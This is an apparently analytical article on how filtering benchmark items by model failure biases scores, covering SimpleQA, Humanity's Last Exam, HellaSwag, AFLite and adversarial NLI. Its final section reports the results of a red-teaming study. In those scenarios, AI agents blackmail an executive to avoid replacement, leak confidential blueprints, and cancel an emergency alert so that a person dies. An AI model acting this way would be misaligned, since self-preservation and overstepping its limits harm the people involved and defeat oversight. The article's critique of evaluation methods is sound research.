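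A question that a model solves 90% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, of producing at least one failure in four attempts, so a filter that requires only one failure keeps about a third of such easy questions. In the pool of 1,000 items from the previous section, this filter keeps about 719 items, 138 of them easy, and the expected fresh score is 41%. Requiring four failures out of four keeps about 216 items, and the expected fresh score is 13.5%.

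The label "adversarial" doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The technology news site The Decoder reported that o1-preview scored 42.7% and GPT-4o scored 38.2% in SimpleQA's first results, and warned that these scores reflect particularly difficult questions, not general factual accuracy. The warning is right, but the filter probably lowered these scores much less than it lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The gap between the two models should also be interpreted carefully, because GPT-4o belongs to the model family used for the filtering.

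### An exam made from one model's failures

Neither of these benchmarks has an unfiltered version that would show the filter's effect. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) comes close to providing one by testing the same trained models on an exam made from the original model's failures and then on a new, unfiltered exam.

Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, had to predict what short programs in the language Lua print, without reasoning first. Training took three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote new programs and predicted the output of each one four times. Any program it got wrong at least once went into a training pool, along with the correct output, obtained by running the program in the Lua interpreter. At the end of each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.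 Schröder ran this process four times with different random seeds, producing four separate series of models, called lineages.

The first exam had 889 programs that the original model had failed on all four attempts. When Schröder ran the original model on them again, it answered 12 correctly. After one round of training, the four lineages answered 92, 131, 118 and 121 correctly. Across the lineages, training turned a wrong answer into a right one 422 times and a right answer into a wrong one 8 times. In every lineage, a standard significance test put the probability of getting such a one-sided result by chance alone below 10⁻²¹.

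The second exam had 2,340 programs and no selection by results. The table shows average accuracy over the four lineages.

| Model | Filtered exam (889 items) | Fresh exam (2,340 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 24.6% | 16.7% |

On the fresh exam, the first round added only 0.4 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.6 to +2.3. Accuracy fell by 37.1 points on the 194 items the original model had answered correctly and rose by 3.8 points on the 2,146 it had missed. In an average lineage, training therefore lost about 72 correct answers and gained about 82. The filtered exam could show gains but almost no losses, because the original model had answered only 12 of its items correctly. The significance test could not detect this problem because it assumes that a useless change would produce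 gains and losses equally often.

Taking the "before" score from a fresh run fixed the invented example of the useless sentence, but it did not help here because the original model's results did not vary between runs. Schröder had the models always choose their most likely next word, and two runs of the original model gave identical results on every item. The instability came from training, which turns many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right even when it adds no skill. Schröder showed this by training again on the same data with a different random seed. In one lineage, the two versions disagreed on 144 items of the fresh exam, with one version right on 87 of them and the other right on 57, although average accuracy over the four lineages hardly changed. A study of training therefore needs an exam whose items were chosen without regard to the original model's failures, or a comparison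 with another model that has also been trained.

Schröder concludes that the first-round gain on the filtered exam was largely a product of selection, but the figures only partly support this. Among items that the original model had missed, the first round fixed about 12% on the filtered exam but only 3.8% on the fresh one. Selection by failure can't explain that difference, because both groups contain only failures. The exams also differed in content, with 25 program templates in the filtered exam and 78 in the fresh one. Schröder had also used the filtered exam in three earlier series of experiments, whose results guided the design of this series, so the method may have come to suit that exam.

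The later rounds did improve the score on the fresh exam, by 5.0 points in the second round and 2.9 in the third, and both uncertainty ranges exclude zero. The filtered exam showed gains of 6.0 and 5.7 points for the same rounds. It was less misleading in these rounds because each new model was compared with a trained model that already had at least 92 right answers, which the new model could get wrong. Over all three rounds, the filtered exam showed a gain of 23 points and the fresh exam 8. This is the kind of selection bias that ROBINS-I covers, although the evidence comes from one small model and one narrow task.

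### Why wrong answer keys accumulate

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer key, so the grader marks a correct answer as a failure. A filter that keeps only the questions a reference model failed will keep nearly all of these while discarding most of the sound questions.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and that the filtering model's answers never match those keys, so it is marked wrong on all 50. If the model is 80% accurate on the 950 sound questions, it fails 190 of them. The benchmark then has 240 questions, of which 50, or 21%, have wrong keys. A more accurate filtering model would raise this share, because it would fail fewer of the sound questions.

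| Filtering model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of the benchmark with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 50 | 12% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |

If b is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the share of wrong keys in the benchmark is b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − a)). The real share will be somewhat lower, because models sometimes make the same mistake as whoever wrote the key.

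Wrong answer keys also limit scores. If 21% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly will score only 79%.

Requiring the reference model to fail an item several times helps exclude items it failed by bad luck, but it also raises the share of wrong answer keys. If 5% of the keys in the example pool of easy, middling and hard items were wrong, requiring one failure would produce a benchmark with about 10% wrong keys, and requiring four would produce one with about 20%. SimpleQA's weaker rule would raise the share only from 5% to about 7%, because it keeps most of the questions with correct keys.

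Evidence from older, unfiltered benchmarks suggests that the figures in this calculation are realistic. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 of them. They found, for example, that about 5% of GSM8K was faulty, at a time when leading models scored about 95% on it. On most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty questions or answer keys, so a "hard" version made from those failures would have consisted largely of faulty items. Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions by inspecting every question that at least one model had failed. Some of those questions were sound, so the filter does keep some of the hard questions its users want.

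### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam combined a strict failure filter with limited checking of the answers. Its reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts examine samples of 200 questions and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one expert's dissent counted as disagreement. An outside group had claimed that about 30% of the biology and chemistry answers were likely wrong. The dispute is partly about what counts as an error, because some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments and are hard for anyone else to check.

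Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They chose text-only, exact-match questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so their 16% is not an estimate for the whole exam, but it is close to the 15.4% and comes from a separate team. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

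The largest audit is *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026). They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of the 1,143 had wrong answer keys. Among the answers that were at fault, the most common defect was that the answer was incorrect.

In their tests on the text-only questions, the scores of seven models rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of the questions had such a change.

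Audits have found problems in about 15% to 25% of the exam, which is within the range the calculation produces. The filter could easily have caused this. It passed about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, so if 3% of all attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would have made up 16% of what reached the reviewers. But expert questions are also hard to write correctly, so the exam might have had many wrong keys even without the filter. Auditing the rejected attempts would help separate the two explanations.

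A better clue is that the faulty questions, once Zhai and colleagues had corrected them, were mostly easier than the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the corrected questions and 43.3% on the full corrected set, and Grok 4.1 scored 43.1% and 29.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on both. This fits the explanation that wrong answer keys let ordinary questions through the filter, while sound questions got through only if they were hard.

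The clue is not conclusive, because models helped with the corrections. Zhai and colleagues compared each key with answers from several leading models and used models to suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. This procedure is more likely to catch a wrong key when models disagree with it than when they happen to match it, so it may have raised the new scores. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but the Qwen model in the results gained no more than the others.

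The wrong answer keys distorted absolute scores more than comparisons between models. All seven models scored higher after the corrections, but their ranking stayed the same. The gap between the strongest and weakest models narrowed slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2.

SimpleQA had a better safeguard, since a second person answered every question independently and OpenAI kept only the questions where the two answers agreed. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) still found incorrect labels, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics, and they produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

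### Filtering in the other direction

Removing the questions that a model never solves also removes most of the questions with wrong answer keys, but it raises the model's score. One example is the 649-question subset of Humanity's Last Exam in *FUSE*, on which Gemini 3 Pro averaged 52.1%. The same checks apply to this kind of subset, with success in place of failure.

Chance matters much less here, because each question had 50 responses and needed only one correct answer to stay in. A question that the model solves 2% of the time has a 64% chance of staying in, and the questions like this that remain will show an average accuracy of about 3%, which is only slightly too high. Almost all of the increase in the score comes from removing the questions that the model never answered correctly.

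If the only rule were to drop questions with no correct response, a reader could recover accuracy on the full pool by multiplying accuracy on the kept questions by the share kept, because the dropped questions all score zero. The researchers started with 2,083 text-only questions, so this would give 52.1% × 649/2,083, or about 16%, far below the 40.4% that Zhai and colleagues measured for the same model on the uncorrected text-only exam.

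A second rule probably explains the mismatch. The researchers requested 100 responses to each question, with a limit on length, and kept only questions for which at least 50 requests succeeded. At an accuracy of about 40%, the missing questions must include many that the model could answer, so this second rule probably removed a large number of them. It may also have favoured easier questions, since hard ones tend to need longer responses. To recover the model's accuracy on the whole exam, a reader would need to know how many questions each rule removed and how the model did on those removed by the second.

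## Checking a dataset built by adversarial filtering

An adversarial filter can make a test harder without discarding any questions. Each HellaSwag item has a short passage, its real continuation, and three wrong endings that the filter selected. A low score therefore means that the model had trouble rejecting wrong answers chosen to fool a model, not that the questions are unusual.

### How HellaSwag got its wrong answers

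HellaSwag replaced SWAG, a 2018 test in which a model reads a video caption and picks the caption that came next. People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models scored under 60%, but Google's language model BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the opening caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. Random guessing gives 25%, so BERT could often recognise the machine-written endings by their style alone.

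They then rebuilt the test with stronger models:

1. They took opening passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. The text that really came next was the right answer.
2. GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote far more wrong endings than the test needed. The procedure assigned several to each passage and kept the rest in reserve.
3. The procedure put a random 80% of the items in a training part and the other 20% in a testing part.
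4. A fresh copy of BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, learned from the training part to tell real endings from generated ones. A model in this role is called a discriminator.
5. When the discriminator easily detected a wrong ending in the testing part, the procedure replaced it with one from the reserve.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeated, with a new split each time, until the discriminator's accuracy settled.
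7. People checked the result, and the researchers replaced machine-written endings that looked realistic.

On the WikiHow passages, BERT-Large's accuracy started between 70% and 90% and fell to about 40%. On the video captions, it fell almost to chance. The passages and correct answers stayed the same throughout the loop.

A simplified calculation shows how replacing the wrong endings can lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a typical machine-written ending has a 5% chance of scoring higher than the real one. Against three such endings, the model picks the real one about 86% of the time (0.95³). If filtering replaces them with endings that each have a 30% chance of scoring higher, accuracy falls to about 34% (0.7³).

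Luck probably matters less here than in a filter that uses a single run. An ending that one copy of BERT-Large misclassifies by chance is checked by other copies in later rounds, whenever its item lands in the testing part again.

The human check was a second filter and, unlike the first, it removed questions. Before this check, people chose the real ending for only 60% of the video items, because many of the machine-written endings were plausible. Several rounds of replacing endings raised this to 94%, and BERT-Large's accuracy rose too. Zellers and colleagues then kept the 25,000 video passages and 45,000 WikiHow passages on which workers agreed most. The gap between people and models on HellaSwag is therefore partly a result of selection, because one filter chose endings that fooled a model and the other chose passages that people found clear.

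### HellaSwag scores in 2019 and now

In 2019 people scored 95.6% and no model reached 50%. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, GPT 41.7%, the smaller BERT-Base 40.5%, and an older system that had reached 59% on SWAG scored 33.3%. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from these results and estimated that reaching human performance would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved.

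Models have since caught up with people on HellaSwag. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured 95.5% for Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed options and writes no text. People had scored 95.7% on the same questions. Jev's developer does not publish its training data, so Jev may have been trained on some of the questions. HellaSwag can still distinguish between weaker models. *Think Twice* (2026) reports scores from 67% to 81% for a group of open base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants.

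BERT-Large scored highest in 2019 even though it had done the filtering. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a dataset adversarial for BERT had become adversarial for every other model too. They were right, but BERT-Large may still have had a handicap of its own. It scored 63% on WikiHow items filtered by BERT-Base and about 41% on items it had filtered itself. Neither figure includes the human check. Some of the 22-point difference arises because a stronger filter finds endings that are harder for any model, and the rest is BERT-Large's own handicap, but these two figures aren't enough to separate the causes. GPT may also have had a handicap, because it generated the wrong endings and may have assigned especially high probability to its own sentences.

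### How AFLite removes whole items

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) works on a finished set of questions and needs no text generator. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to filter a test in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. In one item, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. The items came in pairs called twins, and this item's twin replaces "less" with "more", which changes the answer from Robert to Samuel.

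AFLite first turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. The researchers computed the embeddings with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, after training it on 6,000 items. They then discarded those items, which left about 47,000. In each round, AFLite trained 64 linear classifiers, which are very simple models, to predict answers from the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen items each. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the items outside its own sample. An item's predictability score is the share of these predictions that were correct for that item. AFLite removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring items, provided that they scored at least 0.75, and repeated the process on the rest until a round removed fewer than 500.

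AFLite removed an item in which a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Them" refers to the balls, and a simple classifier can get this right by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey likes. In the first round, an item falls outside a classifier's training sample about 79% of the time, so it receives about 50 predictions. If 48 of the 50 were correct for the monkey item, its score would be 0.96, high enough to put it among the 500 items removed in that round.

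Suppose 27 of the 50 predictions for the item about Robert and Samuel are correct. Its score of 0.54 is close to chance, so it stays. In the next round, the classifiers have fewer items like the monkey one to learn from, so similar items that were nearly removed may become harder to predict. These counts are invented, but AFLite did keep the item about Robert and Samuel.

WinoGrande ended up with 12,282 items. By then, each training sample of 10,000 items took up most of the pool, so each item received only about 12 predictions and its score was less precise than at the start.

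The filter also broke up many twin pairs. AFLite scores each item separately, so it can remove one twin and keep the other. Complete pairs are a useful safeguard because a model that ignores the changed word will give the same answer to both twins and get exactly one right. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the items have no twin, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half.

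RoBERTa had supplied the embeddings for the filtering, but it still scored highest of the models in the first results, at 79.1%, against 64.9% for BERT and 94.0% for people. This can happen because AFLite removes items that a simple classifier can solve from RoBERTa's embeddings, and a fully trained RoBERTa can do much more than that classifier.

### The same models under different filters

AFLite is meant to remove items that models can answer through shortcuts. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested this on SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A simple method that looked only at which words tended to go with which answer scored 54.5% before filtering with RoBERTa and 41.9% after. Guessing would score about 33%. The simple method did not use RoBERTa,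 so the drop is good evidence that AFLite removed real shortcuts. RoBERTa also did better on some outside tests after training on the filtered set. On one part of HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words, it scored 46.3% after training on the filtered set and 28.2% after training on the full set.

But the filter removed more than shortcuts. Human accuracy was about 10 points lower on the filtered SNLI, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may discard genuinely easy items. They also tried three models as the filter, and the results show how much a comparison between two models can depend on that choice.

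| Tested | No filter | Filter: ESIM with GloVe | Filter: BERT | Filter: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

ESIM is an older type of language model, and GloVe and ELMo are two ways of representing words for it. The three models rank in the same order in every version of the dataset, but the gaps between them vary. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points without a filter, by 9.6 points when BERT is the filter, and by 5.6 points when RoBERTa is the filter. A reader who saw only the BERT-filtered version would greatly overestimate RoBERTa's advantage on SNLI as a whole.

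As evidence about test sets, the table has an important weakness because Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training items, so each model in a filtered column was trained on different data. Training RoBERTa on a random sample the same size as the RoBERTa-filtered set lowered its score by only about 4 points, so the smaller amount of data was not the main cause of the drop. This comparison does not show how much of the remaining drop came from harder test items and how much from unusual training items.

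### Eighteen filtering models on four datasets

Phang and colleagues removed that ambiguity by filtering only the test items. They used SNLI, MNLI (a relative of SNLI with more varied texts), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. To filter the test items, they trained each of 18 models on a small part of the training data, and AFLite then used that model's embeddings to decide which items to drop. Separately, they trained all 18 models on the full training data and tested them on every filtered set. They repeated both the training and the filtering with three random seeds and averaged the results.

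Stronger filters generally produced harder tests for all the models. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on unfiltered MNLI. When the strongest model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, did the filtering, none scored above 45%. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

The ranking of the models changed with the filter on all four datasets. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the two common-sense tests, but the strongest filters mixed up the order on MNLI and SNLI. Models also did particularly badly on test sets filtered with their own base model, the version before training on a specific task. Nearly all fell several places, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. The model under test and the model behind the filter were separate copies with different training, so the disadvantage must come from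 what they shared.

Ranks can make a small handicap look large. On all of MNLI, the top four models scored within 0.6 points of one another, so the top model could fall three places by losing less than a point.

Phang and colleagues also suggest that the rankings are unstable because the strongest filters leave items on which every model is close to guessing. Random variation would then be enough to reorder the models. This is plausible. If 1,000 items remain and a model scores 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Eighteen models spread evenly between 35% and 45% would be only 0.6 points apart, so neighbouring models could easily change places on a different sample of similar items.

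Noise does not explain all of the reordering, though. It would move models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down, yet no model rose when its own base model was the filter. The rankings also varied on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores did not cluster near chance. Noise probably caused much of the reordering on MNLI and SNLI, but the filtering model also seems to have had a real handicap. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing between two models, because a ranking produced by noise is no more useful than one produced by the filter.

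The surviving items also had more disputed answers, especially under stronger filters. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and the official answer needed at least three votes. If a set contained only items with a three-to-two vote, the people who labelled it would average 60% accuracy. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but mislabelled items probably build up in the filtered set, as wrong answer keys do under a failure filter. They suggest collecting more labels for these items and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide.

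They still consider adversarial filtering usable, but advise testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. In a 2022 workshop abstract, Phang and colleagues also examined TextFooler, which alters the wording of existing items to make a model fail, and reported that it too could produce unstable rankings.

### Questions that people write to fool a model

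ANLI and AdversarialQA used human writers where HellaSwag used a text generator. The writers tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, and the model answered each question as they worked. ANLI uses the same three labels as SNLI and has three rounds. The target model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third.

Phang and colleagues trained models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI. About half scored at chance on the first round. On the later rounds, most scored at chance, apart from the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. A model that knows nothing about a subject should score close to chance, so one that scores well below it must favor wrong answers, as happens when people keep the questions that mislead it.

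AdversarialQA consists of questions about passages, with separate parts written against three different models. All the models tended to do worse on the parts written against stronger models, and the target models' scores again seemed to drop somewhat more than the others'. This is weaker evidence than the AFLite experiments, because only two of the 18 models had served as targets in either dataset.

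ANLI is still difficult for at least some recent models. Deußer and colleagues report that Jev scored 81.4% on the first round, 74.0% on the second and 67.7% on the third. The rounds still have their original order of difficulty years after the target models became obsolete, so the writers probably found some questions that are hard for models in general. Disputed answers could also produce this pattern if they are more common in the later rounds.

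### HellaSwag's other faults

An adversarial filter could have caused some of HellaSwag's problems but not others. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) removed the question text and showed ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. For most of the models, the share was also high when a meaningless Latin placeholder replaced the question.

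A model that understands the question can still choose the same ending without it, because it may spot that the other endings are odd. Accuracy is more informative than whether the choice changes. When Qwen 2.5 32B saw all the endings and named its choice, it scored about 92% with the question and 70% without it. OLMo 2 32B scored 86% and 50%. The question helps, but the models can recognise far too many right answers without it.

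The adversarial filter probably did not create these giveaways, because it was designed to remove them. But it could only remove clues that BERT-Large used, and later models may use others. The human check may have made the problem worse by replacing realistic wrong endings with obviously wrong ones, since BERT-Large did better on the items afterwards.

Chizhov and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for faults in all 10,042 validation questions, the set most people use for testing.

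| Fault | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question text | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical right answer | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Another ending better than the official one | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Another ending just as good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |

The grammatical mistakes in the questions and right answers are ordinary writing errors. The text of the video questions came from existing captions, and the filter never changed it. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the errors in these questions to GPT, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings.

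The filter is a more likely cause of the last two faults. It kept endings that fooled BERT-Large, and an ending as good as the official answer will fool almost any model. This also fits the difference between the two sources, because the filter lowered BERT-Large's accuracy almost to chance on the video captions but only to about 40% on WikiHow. The human check should have caught such endings, but it may have missed some.

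Claude's figure of 21.1% is probably too high. If a fifth of the items had two equally good endings, people would choose the one not marked correct about half the time on those items, and human accuracy would be no more than about 90%. Human accuracy on the validation set in 2019 was 95.7%, based on a majority vote of five people. Comparing the filtered items with the same passages paired with randomly chosen machine-written endings would show more directly how many of these faults the filter added.

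Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a cleaned set of 1,525 questions. Most of the cleaning removed faulty items, but the last step was another outcome-dependent filter. It dropped questions that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the question text. When the researchers then tested the same ten models, the smaller ones scored below chance without the question text, at least partly because of this selection.

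### Evidence from recent language models

Phang and colleagues' models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most could not write text. Ovcharov's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Ukrainian judges' examination suggest that current models have the handicap too. He used only one model as the filter, so his data cannot show whether a different filter would change the rankings of current models. GoldenSwag has the same limitation, because a single group of models chose its items.

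### Signs to look for in the results

A reader can first check whether the filtering model and its relatives rank lower than they do on unfiltered tests of the same skill. If so, the filter is a likely reason, and a score clearly below chance is stronger evidence. A high rank does not rule out a handicap. BERT-Large led the first results on HellaSwag and RoBERTa led those on WinoGrande, but each might have led by more if another model had done the filtering.

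Scores clustered near the guessing rate are a reason to ignore small differences between models. With 1,000 items and scores around 40%, two models whose errors are unrelated need to be roughly 4 points apart before random variation becomes an unlikely explanation. A score of 40% is close to the guessing rate on a three-option test but well above it on a four-option one.

The most useful check is to see whether the ranking of models changes under a different filter, but few datasets come with a second version. For WinoGrande, the researchers released the items that AFLite removed, so a reader can at least compare models on the kept and removed items. But they released the removed items as extra training data, and a model trained on them will have an unfair advantage. The gaps between models can also change when the ranking doesn't. On SNLI, the three models stayed in the same order under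 every filter, but RoBERTa's lead over BERT ranged from 4.2 to 9.6 points.

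## Checking safety scenarios selected because a model misbehaved

Selecting safety scenarios because a model misbehaved in them raises the reported rate of misbehaviour. A small hypothetical pilot illustrates the size of the increase.

### A pilot with 100 scenarios

Suppose a safety team writes 100 scenarios. In 80 of them the model misbehaves 5% of the time, and in the other 20 it misbehaves 40% of the time, so the true rate for the whole pool is 12%. The team doesn't know these rates. It runs each scenario five times in a pilot and keeps the ones in which the model misbehaves at least twice.

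A scenario with a 40% misbehaviour rate passes this filter 66% of the time, so about 13 of the 20 stay in. A scenario with a 5% rate passes only 2.3% of the time, but there are 80 of them, so about two get in by chance. The kept scenarios had a misbehaviour rate of 51% in the pilot, but the rate is 36% on a fresh run.

The team then adds a safety instruction that has no effect, reruns the kept scenarios and compares the result with the pilot. Misbehaviour appears to fall by 30%. An instruction that really halved misbehaviour would appear to cut it by 65%.

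| Bad runs required, out of five | Scenarios kept | Rate in the pilot | Rate on a fresh run | Apparent cut from a useless fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12% | 12% | None |
| 1 | 37 | 33% | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | 15 | 51% | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 6 | 66% | 39% | 40% |

With 15 scenarios and five runs each, the false drop is borderline statistically significant. A pilot of the same design with ten times as many scenarios would make the drop look almost certain, because the bias would stay the same size while the random error shrank.

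Rerunning the selected scenarios before adding the instruction would remove the false drop, but the 36% rate from that run would still be three times the pool's 12%. The 12% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because the scenarios were ones a safety team thought worth writing, not ones drawn from ordinary use.

### How Anthropic built its blackmail scenario

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent deliberately harms the organisation that deployed it. In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. Its instructions tell it to serve American interests. From the emails, it learns that the company is becoming more global in outlook and that an executive called Kyle will replace it later that day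 with a system that shares the new outlook. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model tried to blackmail him.

The researchers had developed the scenario on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, repeatedly revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely. One of them, Aengus Lynch, described "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude" in a post that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

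Many of the revisions closed off harmless options. The final emails imply that colleagues have tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody can reach the chief executive or the rest of the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. Anthropic wanted all the misbehaviour to take one form, which would be easier to count and compare across models. The method suits that purpose, but the published scenario came from a long search for a high rate of misbehaviour.

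### Results for 16 models

The researchers ran the finished scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Blackmail rates ranged from 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to about zero for Llama 4 Maverick. They also ran a version with no assigned goal, where the replacement system had the same priorities as the old one. In a separate espionage scenario, the model did not face replacement, but its goal conflicted with the company's new direction. A supposed competitor asked it for confidential defence blueprints. The table shows nine of the 16 models.

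| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% | 76% |
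| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

Regression to the mean is a small problem here, unlike in the invented pilot, because a rate of 96% from 100 runs has a standard error of only about 2 points. Lucky runs during the search could also have inflated the results for only the two models used in it, not the other 14.

Lasting selection matters much more. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs, but in almost none once the researchers removed the goal conflict. In the espionage scenario, it leaked the blueprints in 99% of runs. Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate but had the ninth-highest espionage rate. Because results vary this much between scenarios, no single column is a good guide to which model is safer in general. The comparison is probably also unfair to Claude, because Anthropic did not search for scenarios in which other developers' models misbehave and Claude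 does not.

In one of the study's experiments, which comes close to showing a pool of candidate scenarios, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario. It leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, 57% when it was American interests, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. The average over the eight goals was about 35%. A team that tried all eight and published only the worst result would report 84%, and fresh runs would give a similar figure because very little of it is due to chance.

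Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail Kyle with the standard prompt, but its blackmail rate rose to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. This is good evidence that the model can behave this way, but the 12% can't be compared with GPT-4o's 15%, which was measured without a prompt adjusted to produce blackmail. How far 12% overstates the rate for similar prompts depends on how many additions the researchers tried.

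### The control conditions and the attempted fix

The study also included control versions of both scenarios, with no threat to the model and no goal conflict. No model blackmailed anyone in these versions, and only one run, by Llama 4 Maverick, produced a leak. The threat or the conflict therefore caused the behaviour in the scenarios tested. The difference between 96% and zero is far too large to be due to chance, but it might be much smaller in a scenario that nobody had revised to produce blackmail.

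The researchers then added instructions that directly forbade the harmful actions. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its espionage rate fell from 96% to 75% when it faced both the threat and the conflict. A drop of 59 points over 100 runs can't be regression to the mean, so the instructions did reduce blackmail. Anthropic concluded that simple instructions don't reliably prevent such behaviour. That is true of these scenarios, but the same instructions might work better in ordinary use, where the model would have other options.

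In a third scenario, the researchers filtered out models instead of scenarios. Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts in a control version, where it had no reason to let Kyle die, reasoning that it had probably misunderstood the situation. Most of the ten remaining models cancelled the alert in over half of their runs.

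The exclusion is reasonable, but "most models" here means most of the ten that remained. The six excluded models included the four with the lowest blackmail rates, so the full group might have looked less alarming. The cut-off is also noisy. If the control had 100 runs, a model with a true cancellation rate of 3% would have about a one in five chance of being included.

### What survives the selection

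A scenario in which a model misbehaves shows that the behaviour exists, however many earlier drafts of the scenario failed to elicit it. For example, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in a simulation without being instructed to.

The finding that the behaviour transfers to other models also holds up. According to Lynch, prompts that the team had optimised for Claude worked without modification on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1. thezvi gives this a lot of weight because it makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation, which seems right. But the models could still share a quirk, such as a tendency to continue a story in the direction it seems to be heading. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts put many important details close together, which may have nudged the models to use all of them.

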